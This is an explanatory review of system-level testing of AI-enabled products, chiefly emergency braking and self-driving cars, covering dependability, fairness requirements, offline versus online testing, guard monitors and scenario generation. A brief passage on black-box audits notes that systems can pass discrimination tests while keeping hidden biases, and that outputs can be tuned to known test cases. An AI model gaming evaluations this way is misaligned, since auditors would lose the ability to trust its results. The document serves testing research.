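# Testing whole AI systems for dependability and conformity with moral and legal rules

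## What does it mean to test a whole system for dependability or moral conduct?

System-level testing of artificial intelligence is a branch of software engineering in which testers run a complete product, such as a car or a chatbot, in a real or simulated environment and judge how it behaves. Part of that behaviour comes from an *AI component*, which engineers trained on data or built with some other AI method. The rest comes from ordinary software and hardware. The tests can check whether the product does its job, whether it does so reliably enough to deserve trust, and whether it follows legal and moral rules.

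In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera at the front of the car sends images to a vision network, which marks the pedestrians in them, and a radar measures distances. Ordinary software combines their outputs, estimates how soon the car would hit something, and brakes if the driver has not. Testers can ask whether the system brakes when a person steps into the road, whether it does so reliably over years and in bad weather, and whether it protects all pedestrians equally or stops more often for adults than for children.

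Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a study in which the perception models of self-driving systems missed children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults, on average. This is some reason to test whether a whole car hits more children, which the finding does not show. Tang and colleagues knew of no comprehensive evaluation of fairness at the level of the whole car.

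### Scenario, trace and verdict

In this example, the *system under test* consists of the network, radar, software, brakes, and the connections between them. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tests of a component from tests of the integrated parts and of the full system. A component test might run the vision network on ten thousand labelled photographs and count the pedestrians it misses. A system-level test puts the car on a street, usually a simulated one, and records what the car does.

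Most system-level tests are *black-box* tests, in which the tester uses only the system's inputs and observed outputs. The input is a *scenario*, a description of the environment and its events over time. A driving scenario might specify the width of the street, the rain, a van that brakes, and a pedestrian who leaves the kerb two seconds later. Running the system in the scenario produces a *trace*, the recorded sequence of states and actions. Tang and colleagues write this as a function, π = ADS(s), where ADS is the automated driving system, s the scenario and π the trace. A procedure called the *test oracle* then decides whether the trace passes or fails.

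The oracle, which decides whether a test run passes, is easy to build for plain braking. Wotawa (2021), in *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, uses the time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash; many applications also treat small positive values as unwanted. He shows a simulated run in which a vehicle ahead brakes and the car behind it brakes too. One pedestrian crosses safely from the left. The car then hits a second pedestrian coming from the right, whom the braking system had missed, so the run can be judged a failure without a theory of ethics.

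The same oracle is little help with the other two questions. One run cannot show that the car is reliable. Testing for equal protection requires a comparison, so a collision with a child is not evidence of unequal treatment unless the tester knows what the car would have done with an adult in the same place.

### Dependability, and how it breaks down

Much of the vocabulary for reliability comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). In the paper, *service* means a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. The paper's original definition of dependability is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. To give a criterion for when trust is justified, the paper also defines dependability as the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so a system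 can fail occasionally and still be dependable.

They divide dependability into five attributes, which look like this for the brake:

- **Availability** is readiness for correct service. The function is on and working when somebody steps out.
- **Reliability** is continuity of correct service. The function goes on working for the length of the drive.
- **Safety** is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A missed pedestrian violates it, and so might an emergency stop for a shadow on a motorway.
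- **Integrity** is the absence of improper alterations, for instance to the stored braking thresholds.
- **Maintainability** is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs, such as a new camera.

The attributes of dependability can conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues note of availability and safety. A brake that switches itself off in heavy rain causes fewer false stops, but it is also unavailable when drivers see worst. No system has any of the attributes absolutely, because faults are unavoidable, so people must decide how much failure to accept, and that limit can change. The first contract for a new American air traffic control system allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year. The new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much. Avižienis and colleagues cite this as an example of requirements set too high without justification.

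Their taxonomy distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of the error. For example, the fault might be that the images used to train the car's vision network include hardly any children in dark clothes at dusk. When a child in a dark coat steps out one evening, the network detects no pedestrian, and the resulting error is that the child is missing from the car's internal list of objects. The failure is that the car doesn't brake and hits the child.

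If the network misses an obstacle but the radar detects it, and the software brakes on the radar signal alone, the car stops and the error does not become a failure of the car. Wotawa relies on this when he argues that a wrong result from an AI component need not be a problem for the whole system, provided the system can detect the critical case and react to it. Whether something counts as an error or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The miss is a failure of the network but only an error within the car, so a component test and a system-level test of the same product may count different things.

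The first link in the chain, the fault, is harder to identify in learned components. Jöckel and colleagues point out that in conventional software, engineers can locate the fault behind a particular failure and fix it. They find no equivalent of such a fault in a trained model, and the remedy is to build a new model and collect a new test set. One can still call the thin training data a fault, since a fault is defined only as a judged or supposed cause, but no one can point to a faulty line of code. Testers can run a black-box test without knowing the fault, though Wotawa admits that finding the root cause afterwards may be complicated.

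Avižienis and colleagues also define failure by what the system is meant to do, not by its written specification. If a service meets the specification but is still unacceptable to its users, the specification was at fault. They add that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They were writing about ordinary computing, but this applies even more to a braking system whose specification never mentions children.

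### Rates and rules

A dependability criterion is a rate or a bound. For example, let p be the probability that the system fails in one encounter with a pedestrian, and let θ be the highest probability people will accept. The criterion is p ≤ θ. Requirements on learned components tend to take this form. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of a component that must detect stop signs with a probability of 91%, because nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, likewise states targets for accuracy, robustness and fairness as thresholds instead of yes-or-no conditions.

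A *normative rule*, by contrast, states what a system must, may or must not do, and comes from law, policy or morality. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, write such rules in a small formal language. One rule requires a robot that helps patients dress to begin within ten minutes of the patient asking, unless the curtains are open. Each obligation in this language specifies an event, whether it must or must not occur, and a time limit. An "unless" clause cancels the obligation or replaces it with another. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern of a default with exceptions, and notes that such rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives.

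Feng and colleagues define the meaning of a rule over traces, so every possible trace either respects a rule r or breaks it. If A(r) is the set of traces that respect r, the system conforms to r when π ∈ A(r) for every trace π it can produce. A single bad trace therefore refutes the claim that the car never runs a red light, but it is very weak evidence against the claim that the car runs fewer than one red light in a million.

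The test oracle also has to include permissions, even though no trace can violate one. For example, if traffic law lets a driver cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, an oracle without that permission will fail cars for lawful driving.

The two shapes can be combined. Someone who accepts that no machine is perfect may ask only that the probability of breaking rule r stay below θ, which makes compliance with the rule a matter of dependability. There is a precedent in computer security, where Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a set of constraints and a breach of it as a security failure. They also allow that the policy itself may be at fault, if it did not describe what people wanted from it.

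Meeting a safety limit does not guarantee equal protection. Suppose a manufacturer accepts at most 5 collisions per 1,000 simulated crossings, and its system hits 1 adult per 1,000 adult crossings and 4 children per 1,000 child crossings. Both rates are within the limit, yet a child runs four times the risk. A system that hits 9 per 1,000 in each group protects them equally but is undependable, because it exceeds the limit.

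The word "equally" is still too vague to test. According to *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025), a fairness requirement has to specify whom it protects, which notion of fairness applies and what the relevant law demands. For the brake, one might require equal collision rates for adults and children, or the same braking in any two scenarios that differ only in the pedestrian's age. A car that brakes too late for children by day and for adults by night, equally often, meets the first requirement but violates the second. The German ethics commission's guidelines on automated driving, which Tang and colleagues draw on, prohibit any discrimination by age or gender in unavoidable accidents. Although this is a prohibition, a tester needs at least two traces to detect a breach of it.

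### Wotawa's four positions

Wotawa's position paper treats dependability and conformity with moral rules as properties that the same system-level test should check. It states four positions.

One position is that testing should look for interactions between the system and its environment that lead to unexpected behaviour. Testers must therefore cover the parts with AI, the parts without it, and the interactions between them. Measuring only the AI component's performance may not be enough.

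In Position 2, Wotawa calls for well-defined processes of certification and homologation, the official approval of a vehicle for the road. These processes should build on existing guidelines for trustworthy AI and, ideally, run automatically. He wants automation because manufacturers update their software regularly, and any update could make a safe system unsafe.

In Position 3, Wotawa recommends two ways of finding critical scenarios. Combinatorial testing tries combinations of conditions in the environment, and search-based testing repeatedly varies the most promising scenarios to find more critical ones. Wotawa calls both effective, based on simulated trials with emergency braking.

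Position 4 concerns the oracle. When nobody knows the right output, a tester can use *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected. If a chatbot's answers should not depend on the user's race or sex, the tester changes the race or sex and checks whether the answer changes. Wotawa is more cautious here, saying that the method "seems to be of use". He cites successes with chatbots and logic-based reasoning and asks for more experiments elsewhere.

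The positions are sensible but unevenly supported. The evidence for Position 3 is about crashes, and only Position 4 gives testers a way to judge moral conduct. Wotawa also says that, for cars, testers can always use the time to collision to decide whether a test has passed. Tang and colleagues study unavoidable collisions, where this measure fails because the time to collision reaches zero whatever the car does. The moral question in these cases is whom the car hits.

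### Is obeying the law part of the job?

Wotawa places moral and ethical rules among the "functional and non-functional requirements" of a system but does not say which of the two they are. In textbooks, a functional requirement concerns what a system does, and a non-functional one concerns how it does it, for example how reliably or fairly. Authors who apply this distinction to law and morality reach different conclusions.

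Tang and colleagues count avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law and reaching the destination as functional requirements, and morality as a non-functional one. *On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) classes legal and cultural constraints as non-functional, and Feng and colleagues call social, legal and ethical rules "normative non-functional requirements". A year later, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Feng's paper, describes the same kind of rule as having both functional and non-functional aspects. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025), which compares two European Union laws, on the security of digital products and on data protection, reports a similar split among readers of the data protection law. It suggests treating legal compliance as one overall non-functional requirement and deriving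 functional requirements from it where possible.

Glinz has a good explanation for this confusion. Whether a requirement counts as functional or non-functional depends on how somebody words it. His example is unauthorised access to customer data. A requirement that the system prevent such access is non-functional, and so is a requirement that its probability stay below 10⁻⁵. A requirement that the database admit only users with a valid name and password is functional, although all three concern security. The wording also determines how testers can check a requirement. They can test or formally verify an operational statement and measure a quantitative one, but they have no direct way to verify a qualitative one.

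Requirements for the brake can also be qualitative, quantitative or operational. "Protect all pedestrians equally" is qualitative. "Collision rates for adults and children shall differ by less than a stated amount" is quantitative. "The software shall apply one braking threshold to every object classified as a person" is operational, and it is the easiest of the three to test. But a car can satisfy it and still hit more children if the vision network fails to classify children as persons. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) warns of interpretation bias when people translate ethical or legal norms into technical constraints, and this looks like an example.

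The label affects how much testing a requirement gets. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) classified 530 requirements that companies had labelled non-functional in 11 industrial specifications. It found that 75% described the system's behaviour, and that engineers could have written system tests for about half. Earlier studies it cites found that companies describe such requirements vaguely, often don't quantify them, and test them less thoroughly than functional ones. On that evidence, Tang and colleagues' division would lead engineers to test requirements about red lights more thoroughly than requirements about the treatment of children.

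The size of the effect is uncertain. In a preliminary round, independent raters agreed so seldom that Eckhardt and colleagues had to refine their categories, and two of them then classified the requirements together. The team had seen separate documents for the two kinds of requirement lead to failed acceptance tests in some projects, but knew of no study that measured what would change if companies treated both kinds alike.

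## Why test the whole system if the AI component has already been tested?

Testing an AI component alone takes less time and equipment than testing the whole system. Engineers can run a steering network on thousands of recorded images without a car or a simulator, whereas a single simulated drive took up to 30 minutes in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021). System-level tests are still worth running because component results often don't carry over to the whole system. A component test can overstate the danger, since the system may tolerate the component's errors. It can also miss failures caused by a combination of outputs that are each acceptable.

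### Errors that the system absorbs

The numbers in this version of the emergency brake example are invented. The vision network misses 20 of every 1,000 pedestrians, the radar misses 50, and the software brakes if either detects the person. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. For every 1,000 pedestrians, a component test of the network would count 20 misses, and a system-level test would count one failure to brake.

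*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much error Pylot, an open-source driving system, tolerates. Pylot has separate modules for perception (detecting objects), prediction (estimating where they will go), planning (choosing a path) and control (steering and braking). In a simulator, the team took 100 scenarios that Pylot normally handled without failing, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times.

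Resizing or shifting the boxes around detected objects by up to 10% caused the system to fail in 3% of runs on average. At 50%, it failed in 19%. Errors of up to 0.1 metres in the predicted paths of other road users caused failures in 1% of runs, and errors of up to 1 metre caused failures in 45%.

These figures probably overstate the system's tolerance of errors. The noise never removed an object altogether, and missing a pedestrian is worse than drawing a box badly. The noise was also random, whereas a network trained on too few images of people in dark coats will tend to make the same mistake in frame after frame. Still, the experiment shows that tolerance varies a lot with the module and the size of the error, and an accuracy score for the component gives no information about either.

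### Acceptable outputs that add up to a failure

For the opposite case, again with invented numbers, suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and its steering network leaves it pointing 1° too far to the right. The car drifts sideways by 10 × sin 1°, or about 0.17 metres, every second, so after six seconds it is about a metre from the centre of its lane. If engineers accept errors of up to 2.5° per image, all the network's outputs pass. If another network errs by 1° to the right on one image and 1° to the left on the next, its average error size is the same, but the car stays in its lane. The car's path depends on the direction and order of the errors, which an average of their sizes doesn't measure.

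A recorded dataset can't reveal this drift, because the next image shows the road from wherever the human driver had steered. When the network itself drives, each output changes the next input, forming a *closed loop*.

Parts of a system can also fail together without any drift. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across its path. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, a laser scanner, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the software that tracks moving objects never worked out where she was heading. The sensors would have passed a component test that checked only whether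 they detected an obstacle.

### Offline and online tests of the same network

Several teams have each tested a driving network both offline and online. In an *offline* test, the network processes recorded images and the tester compares its outputs with the right answers. In an *online* test, the network drives in a closed loop and the tester checks where the car goes.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two for three publicly available steering networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They generated 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The team chose the offline limit to match the online one: at 30 km/h, an error of 2.5° that lasts 2.7 seconds takes a car about a metre off course. Ul Haq and colleagues report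 these results, in numbers of scenarios:

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in roughly half to two thirds of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but failed online. The other two cases were near the limits, and the cars passed online only because the road ended before they had drifted far enough to fail. In one scenario, the error on every image was below 1° and the car still left its lane.

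The team also looked for conditions under which an offline test would be enough, such as straight roads or dry weather, so that engineers could run fewer simulations. Their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

One weakness of this comparison is that the networks drove badly, failing online in 224 of 270 runs. A tester who ignored the offline results and always predicted failure would have been right 83% of the time. The offline test could have been too pessimistic only in the 46 runs that didn't fail.

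*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) replicated the original version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which covered two networks and 50 scenarios, and raised other objections to it. In the 2019 study, the right answers for the offline test came from the simulator's autopilot, which knows the whole road and follows a different path from the network's. The autopilot therefore encounters different images, especially shortly before the network fails. The study also averaged the error over the whole drive, so a few seconds of bad steering could have little effect on the result.

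Stocco and colleagues looked only at the images the network had received just before a failure. For each one, they found the most similar image in the training data and used its steering angle as the right answer. They did this in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. Measured this way, offline and online results mostly agreed, and in most sequences that ended in failure, the offline errors visibly built up.

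Stocco and colleagues show that offline analysis of the images before a failure can explain it. This is a good reply to the claim that the errors are invisible offline. It is a much weaker argument for skipping online tests, because explaining a failure is different from predicting it, and testers can select those images only after an online test has produced a failure.

The most recent comparison, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), uses a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat. The car ran either a network that turns camera images into steering commands or a modular system that detects obstacles by geometric clustering of lidar data. The study disturbed the camera and lidar data in 72 ways, for example with artificial rain, blur or noise, first on a recorded drive. It then disturbed the live data while the car drove itself at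 20 km/h along a public street with parked vehicles, using the disturbances that the hardware could compute fast enough.

The results disagreed in both directions. Here are two examples from each system:

| Disturbance | Offline effect | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, high-pass filter | Small (mean squared steering error 0.10) | Collision after 96% of the route, at the highest strength |
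| Camera, raindrops | Larger (0.80) | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Lidar, impulse noise | Small (96% of detections kept) | Failed at all three strengths |
| Lidar, random loss of points | Larger (74% kept) | Completed the route at the highest strength |

Many of the lidar failures probably had a cause similar to the one in the Uber case. The car briefly lost track of parked vehicles and then detected them again, which Lambertenghi and colleagues think kept the planning software from settling on a stable path. The share of vehicles detected within five metres stayed at 94% or more in the runs that didn't fail, so the problem is hard to see even in a count taken on the road. The clustering method isn't a neural network, which suggests that component and system results can also differ when the component isn't learned.

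The study's 119 road runs cover dozens of disturbances at several strengths each, so a single table entry may rest on one drive. I would not read much into any one entry, but there are too many mismatches for a single odd run to explain.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Engineers sometimes use *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, to judge whether they have tested a component enough. Coverage is informative for conventional software, because a line that no test has executed may contain an undetected error. It is much less informative for a typical vision network, which runs the same arithmetic for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of the code. The network's behaviour depends on its trained weights, which code coverage does not measure.

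*Neuron coverage* is an attempt to adapt the idea to networks. For a set of test inputs T, it is

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with aₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T) / N,

where aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, t is a threshold and N is the number of neurons. The right answers appear nowhere in this formula, so a test set can reach full coverage while the network gets every image wrong. For a network that processes images one at a time, the order of the images makes no difference either, although order decided whether the car in the steering example left its lane. And the formula leaves out the radar, the brakes and the software between them.

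Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that neural coverage, like accuracy and the diversity of inputs, gives limited evidence about a system's safety. This is expert judgement rather than a measurement, since it comes from a position paper that grew out of a research seminar. The comparisons of offline and online testing give it some indirect support. Ul Haq and colleagues found that average steering error correlated only weakly with how far the car strayed (a rank correlation below 0.5 for all three networks). Steering error at least compares the network's outputs with the right answers, so it would be surprising if neural coverage, which ignores the right answers, did better.

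Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around the network. It can show, for instance, that no test has run the branch that applies the brakes based on the radar signal alone.

### Guards

If nobody can show that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can try to depend on it less. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a *guard*, a simpler component that checks the AI component's proposed actions during operation and steps in when a check fails. Zheng and colleagues include a version called a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally drives and a simple verified controller takes over if a monitor detects a violation.

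Using a guard to constrain an AI component works best when the guard needs no AI of its own. For example, an AI-controlled drone may have to stay inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers can verify both systems by established methods, whatever the AI does.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. The guard needs the locations of pedestrians to check whether an action is safe, and these usually come from the same perception network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits her.

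An emergency brake with simple, conventional sensing avoids this dependence but covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents of human drivers into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of them. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. More sophisticated guards could detect danger earlier and brake less abruptly, but they would need learned perception, so the guards themselves would have to be checked.

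Adding a guard therefore means that testers need evidence that it detects the hazards it is responsible for, acts early enough, and responds safely in the surrounding traffic. They also need to know how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Ordinary driving gives little evidence about any of this if the AI component rarely proposes a dangerous action. Testers can get more evidence by deliberately sending the guard dangerous actions.

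The hardest thing to show is that the guard and the component don't fail together. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive. Combinations of different perception systems tend to be more reliable than single ones, but there is no feasible way to validate that their failures are independent, and little reason to believe they are. Some situations are hard to interpret and may cause all the components to fail at once.

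The emergency brake shows how much this matters. Keep the invented miss rates of 2% for the network and 5% for the radar, but suppose that one pedestrian in ten steps out from behind a parked van. For these pedestrians the network misses 11% and the radar 41%. For everyone else, each misses 1%. The overall rates are the same as before, so the component tests give the same results. But the probability that both miss is now

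0.1 × 0.11 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0046.

The car fails to brake for 4.6 pedestrians per 1,000 instead of one. The useful figure is how often the radar misses a pedestrian whom the network has also missed, which is 0.0046 / 0.02, or 23%, rather than the 5% that a separate test of the radar would suggest. Testers can estimate it by collecting situations in which the network fails and running the whole system in them. The estimate will hold only for situations like those they collected, so it doesn't answer Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, but it is better than multiplying the two average failure rates.

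Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for imperfect guards as one layer among several. Nuclear power stations have a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer. A car could likewise have a learned safety system between the main driving system and a conventional emergency brake.

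### What black-box tests hide

Most system-level tests, however, are black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their paper covers AI systems in general, including language models, but two of their objections also apply to cars.

One reason to test the whole system is that a black-box tester can't study the parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a filter that checks its output. A tester who can't tell which one caused the refusal doesn't know whether the model would still refuse in a product without the filter.

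The results of testing an AI component depend on which inputs the tester chooses. No one can try every input, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which are relevant. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. Developers who know the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

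Experiments on driving systems support both objections. Wang and colleagues ran two existing search-based black-box testing tools on Pylot for six hours each. The first found 98 collisions and the second found 265. The team could not attribute 47 of the first tool's collisions and 190 of the second's to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors. Of the second tool's 75 attributable collisions, 57 came from the prediction module, so a developer would have learned a lot about one weak module and little about the others.

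*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a car that copes with the most dangerous situations can still fail in easier ones. Testers often assume otherwise and concentrate on the most dangerous situations. All four of the AI autopilots in the study had safety failures in test cases that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected types of scenario.

Both objections are sound, but the one about hidden parts applies only to black-box access, because testers can run the complete car and also record what its modules send each other. They can then find a failure by testing the whole system and explain it by analysing the components.

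*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces failures of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, by running its planning module alone. When the whole system runs, the same simulated scenario doesn't always end the same way. In one example, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 repetitions, so a developer who wants to examine the failure may have to run the scenario many times before it happens again. The planning module by itself, however, always produces the same path from the same inputs. The team recorded the messages between modules during the simulated drives, reconstructed the planning module's inputs, and ran the module on them. This reproduced all 658 collisions that eight test generators had found, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

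Wang and colleagues used the module outputs to direct the search for scenarios. Their tool favours scenarios in which one chosen module makes errors while the others work correctly. It found about 217 collisions attributable to a single module, compared with 79 for the best existing tool.

A test of the planning module alone could have found the same collisions as Huai and colleagues' system-level tests, but someone would have had to know which inputs to try, whereas the complete system supplied them. Similarly, an engineer with only the offline results from the Passat would have had little reason to investigate impulse noise, because it left 96% of the detections intact.

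Both methods need access to the messages between modules, which an outside tester may not have. Neither method works on a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no separate modules. Testers have to examine the inside of such a network to explain its failures.

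## How are the situations that make a system fail found?

Testers can make a system fail without looking inside it. They describe its surroundings, let a program generate scenarios from the description, and run the system in each one. The program can cover combinations of conditions, or it can use the results of earlier runs to look for worse scenarios. On two emergency brakes, looking for worse scenarios produced five to twelve times as many collisions as random testing with about the same number of tests, while covering combinations produced more kinds of collision.

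### Modelling the street instead of the car

In conventional model-based testing, engineers write a model of the system, such as a diagram of a ticket machine's states, and derive tests from it. Nobody can write such a model for a vision network, because its behaviour comes from training. Testers instead model streets, weather and pedestrians, which are much easier to describe.

Wotawa has another reason for modelling the environment. Tests derived from a model of the system check whether the system matches that model, but he wants to know whether the system can handle interactions its developers didn't foresee.

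The model of the environment is often an *ontology*, a formal list of the kinds of things in the environment, their attributes and their relations. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an ontology for emergency brakes, built from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The ontology contains the car under test, one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, each with a starting speed, a position and a few other attributes.

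Anything missing from the model will also be missing from the tests. This model covers only moving road users and leaves out the road itself, which can affect whether a crash happens. *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes a scenario that ended safely on a dry road but in a crash on a wet one.

### Combinatorial testing

Crashes often happen only when several conditions occur together. For a Tesla crash in Taiwan in 2020, Wotawa's slides list a bridge before the truck that the car hit, a curved lane, the truck's white colour and a driver who didn't react. No one can test every combination of conditions, but most failures may depend on only a few of them. Combinatorial testing relies on this and covers every combination of any two conditions, or any three, but larger combinations only by chance.

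The tester first chooses the *parameters* of the scenario and a few *values* for each. If a scenario for the emergency brake has five parameters (the car's speed, the pedestrian, the weather, the light and the pedestrian's clothing) with four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The 16 tests in this table, one per cell, cover every pair of values. "Lamps" means a night with street lamps and "dark" a night without them.

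| Car's speed | Adult walking | Adult running | Child walking | Child running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | dry, day, white | rain, dusk, red | fog, lamps, grey | snow, dark, black |
| 30 km/h | rain, lamps, black | dry, dark, grey | snow, day, red | fog, dusk, white |
| 40 km/h | fog, dark, red | snow, lamps, white | dry, dusk, black | rain, day, grey |
| 50 km/h | snow, dusk, grey | fog, day, black | rain, dark, white | dry, lamps, red |

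For any two parameters, each combination of their values appears in exactly one test. For example, fog and black clothing occur together only in the test where an adult runs out in front of a car going 50 km/h. Fewer than 16 tests wouldn't be enough, because two parameters with four values each have 16 combinations and a test can contain only one of them.

A set of tests like this is called a *covering array*. It has *strength* t if every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test. The table has strength 2 and contains only a quarter of the possible three-value combinations. Its only test with a running child at 50 km/h is under street lamps, so the 16 tests would miss a brake failure that occurs only with a running child at that speed in the dark. Covering every three-value combination takes 64 tests, still far fewer than the full 1,024.

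Real models are larger. In Wotawa's slides, a model of an emergency brake's surroundings has 39 parameters. His tool covered all 71,337 allowed pairs with 993 tests, because each test contains hundreds of pairs. Covering the 8.2 million triples took 34,634 tests, which would take 24 days to run at one minute per simulation.

The tester also has to state *constraints*, which exclude impossible combinations. In Klück and colleagues' model, two pedestrians can't stand in the same place, and a scenario with one pedestrian can't specify a second pedestrian's speed. The generator has to apply these constraints while it builds the array, because deleting the impossible tests afterwards would also remove the valid pairs in them.

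The last step turns each abstract test into a concrete scenario for the simulator. "Child running" becomes a height, a speed, a starting point and a moment to start. These values need to be chosen carefully, because a child who starts too early will be across the road before the car arrives, and the brake will pass the test without being needed.

In *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020) automated the conversion of an ontology into tests and tried it on an emergency brake. Wotawa reports that of 319 tests, 9 led to crashes and 30 counted as critical. One of the crashes was the earlier example in which the brake missed a second pedestrian.

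That scenario combined a braking vehicle ahead, a pedestrian from the left and another from the right. The crash alone doesn't show that all three were necessary, but a tester could find out by removing one at a time and rerunning the scenario. If they were, a set of tests that covers only pairs would include the combination only by chance.

### Search-based testing

A combinatorial test set is fixed before the first simulation, whereas in *search-based testing* the results of each round determine what to test next. *OpenSBT* (2023), a software framework for testing driving systems this way, lists four requirements: a system connected to a simulator, a scenario with adjustable parameters, a *fitness function* that scores each run, and a search algorithm.

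For emergency brakes, the score is usually the *time to collision*, the time two objects would take to collide if both kept their present course and speed. For a car behind a slower vehicle in the same lane, it is

TTC = distance between them / difference in speed.

A car 12 metres behind another vehicle and 8 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The search uses the lowest value in each run. If the car passes two tests, one with a minimum of 3 seconds and the other with 0.4, the algorithm can use that difference to concentrate on scenarios like the second. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for both tests.

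Time to collision is an incomplete score for this search. It doesn't reflect the risk from a pedestrian standing at the kerb, because she isn't on a collision course until she steps out. It also doesn't guide the search towards unnecessary emergency stops.

Klück and colleagues used a *genetic algorithm*, which treats scenarios somewhat like organisms that breed:

1. **Encoding.** Each scenario is a list of six "genes", one for the car under test and one for each other possible road user. A gene holds that road user's speed, position and other attributes, or stays empty.
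2. **Scoring.** The algorithm starts with 40 random scenarios that satisfy the constraints and runs them all. A lower time to collision means a higher fitness.
3. **Selection.** It repeatedly draws three scenarios at random and keeps the fittest.
4. **Crossover.** Pairs of selected scenarios usually exchange some genes. One scenario might contribute a fast car and another a pedestrian who crosses late.
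5. **Mutation.** In some scenarios, the algorithm replaces a few values with random ones. It then checks the constraints again, runs the new scenarios and repeats the process.

Two 2019 papers tested this approach against simpler ones. *Genetic Algorithm-Based Test Parameter Optimization for ADAS System Testing* (2019) simulated a car approaching another from behind, and found that a genetic algorithm was more likely than random selection to produce a crash or near-crash. In *Performance Comparison of Two Search-Based Testing Strategies for ADAS System Validation*, Klück, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) compared a genetic algorithm with random testing and with simulated annealing, which alters one scenario step by step and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They ran each method until the time to collision fell below a limit or the permitted runs were used up, and the genetic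 algorithm needed the fewest runs.

### A comparison with about a thousand tests each

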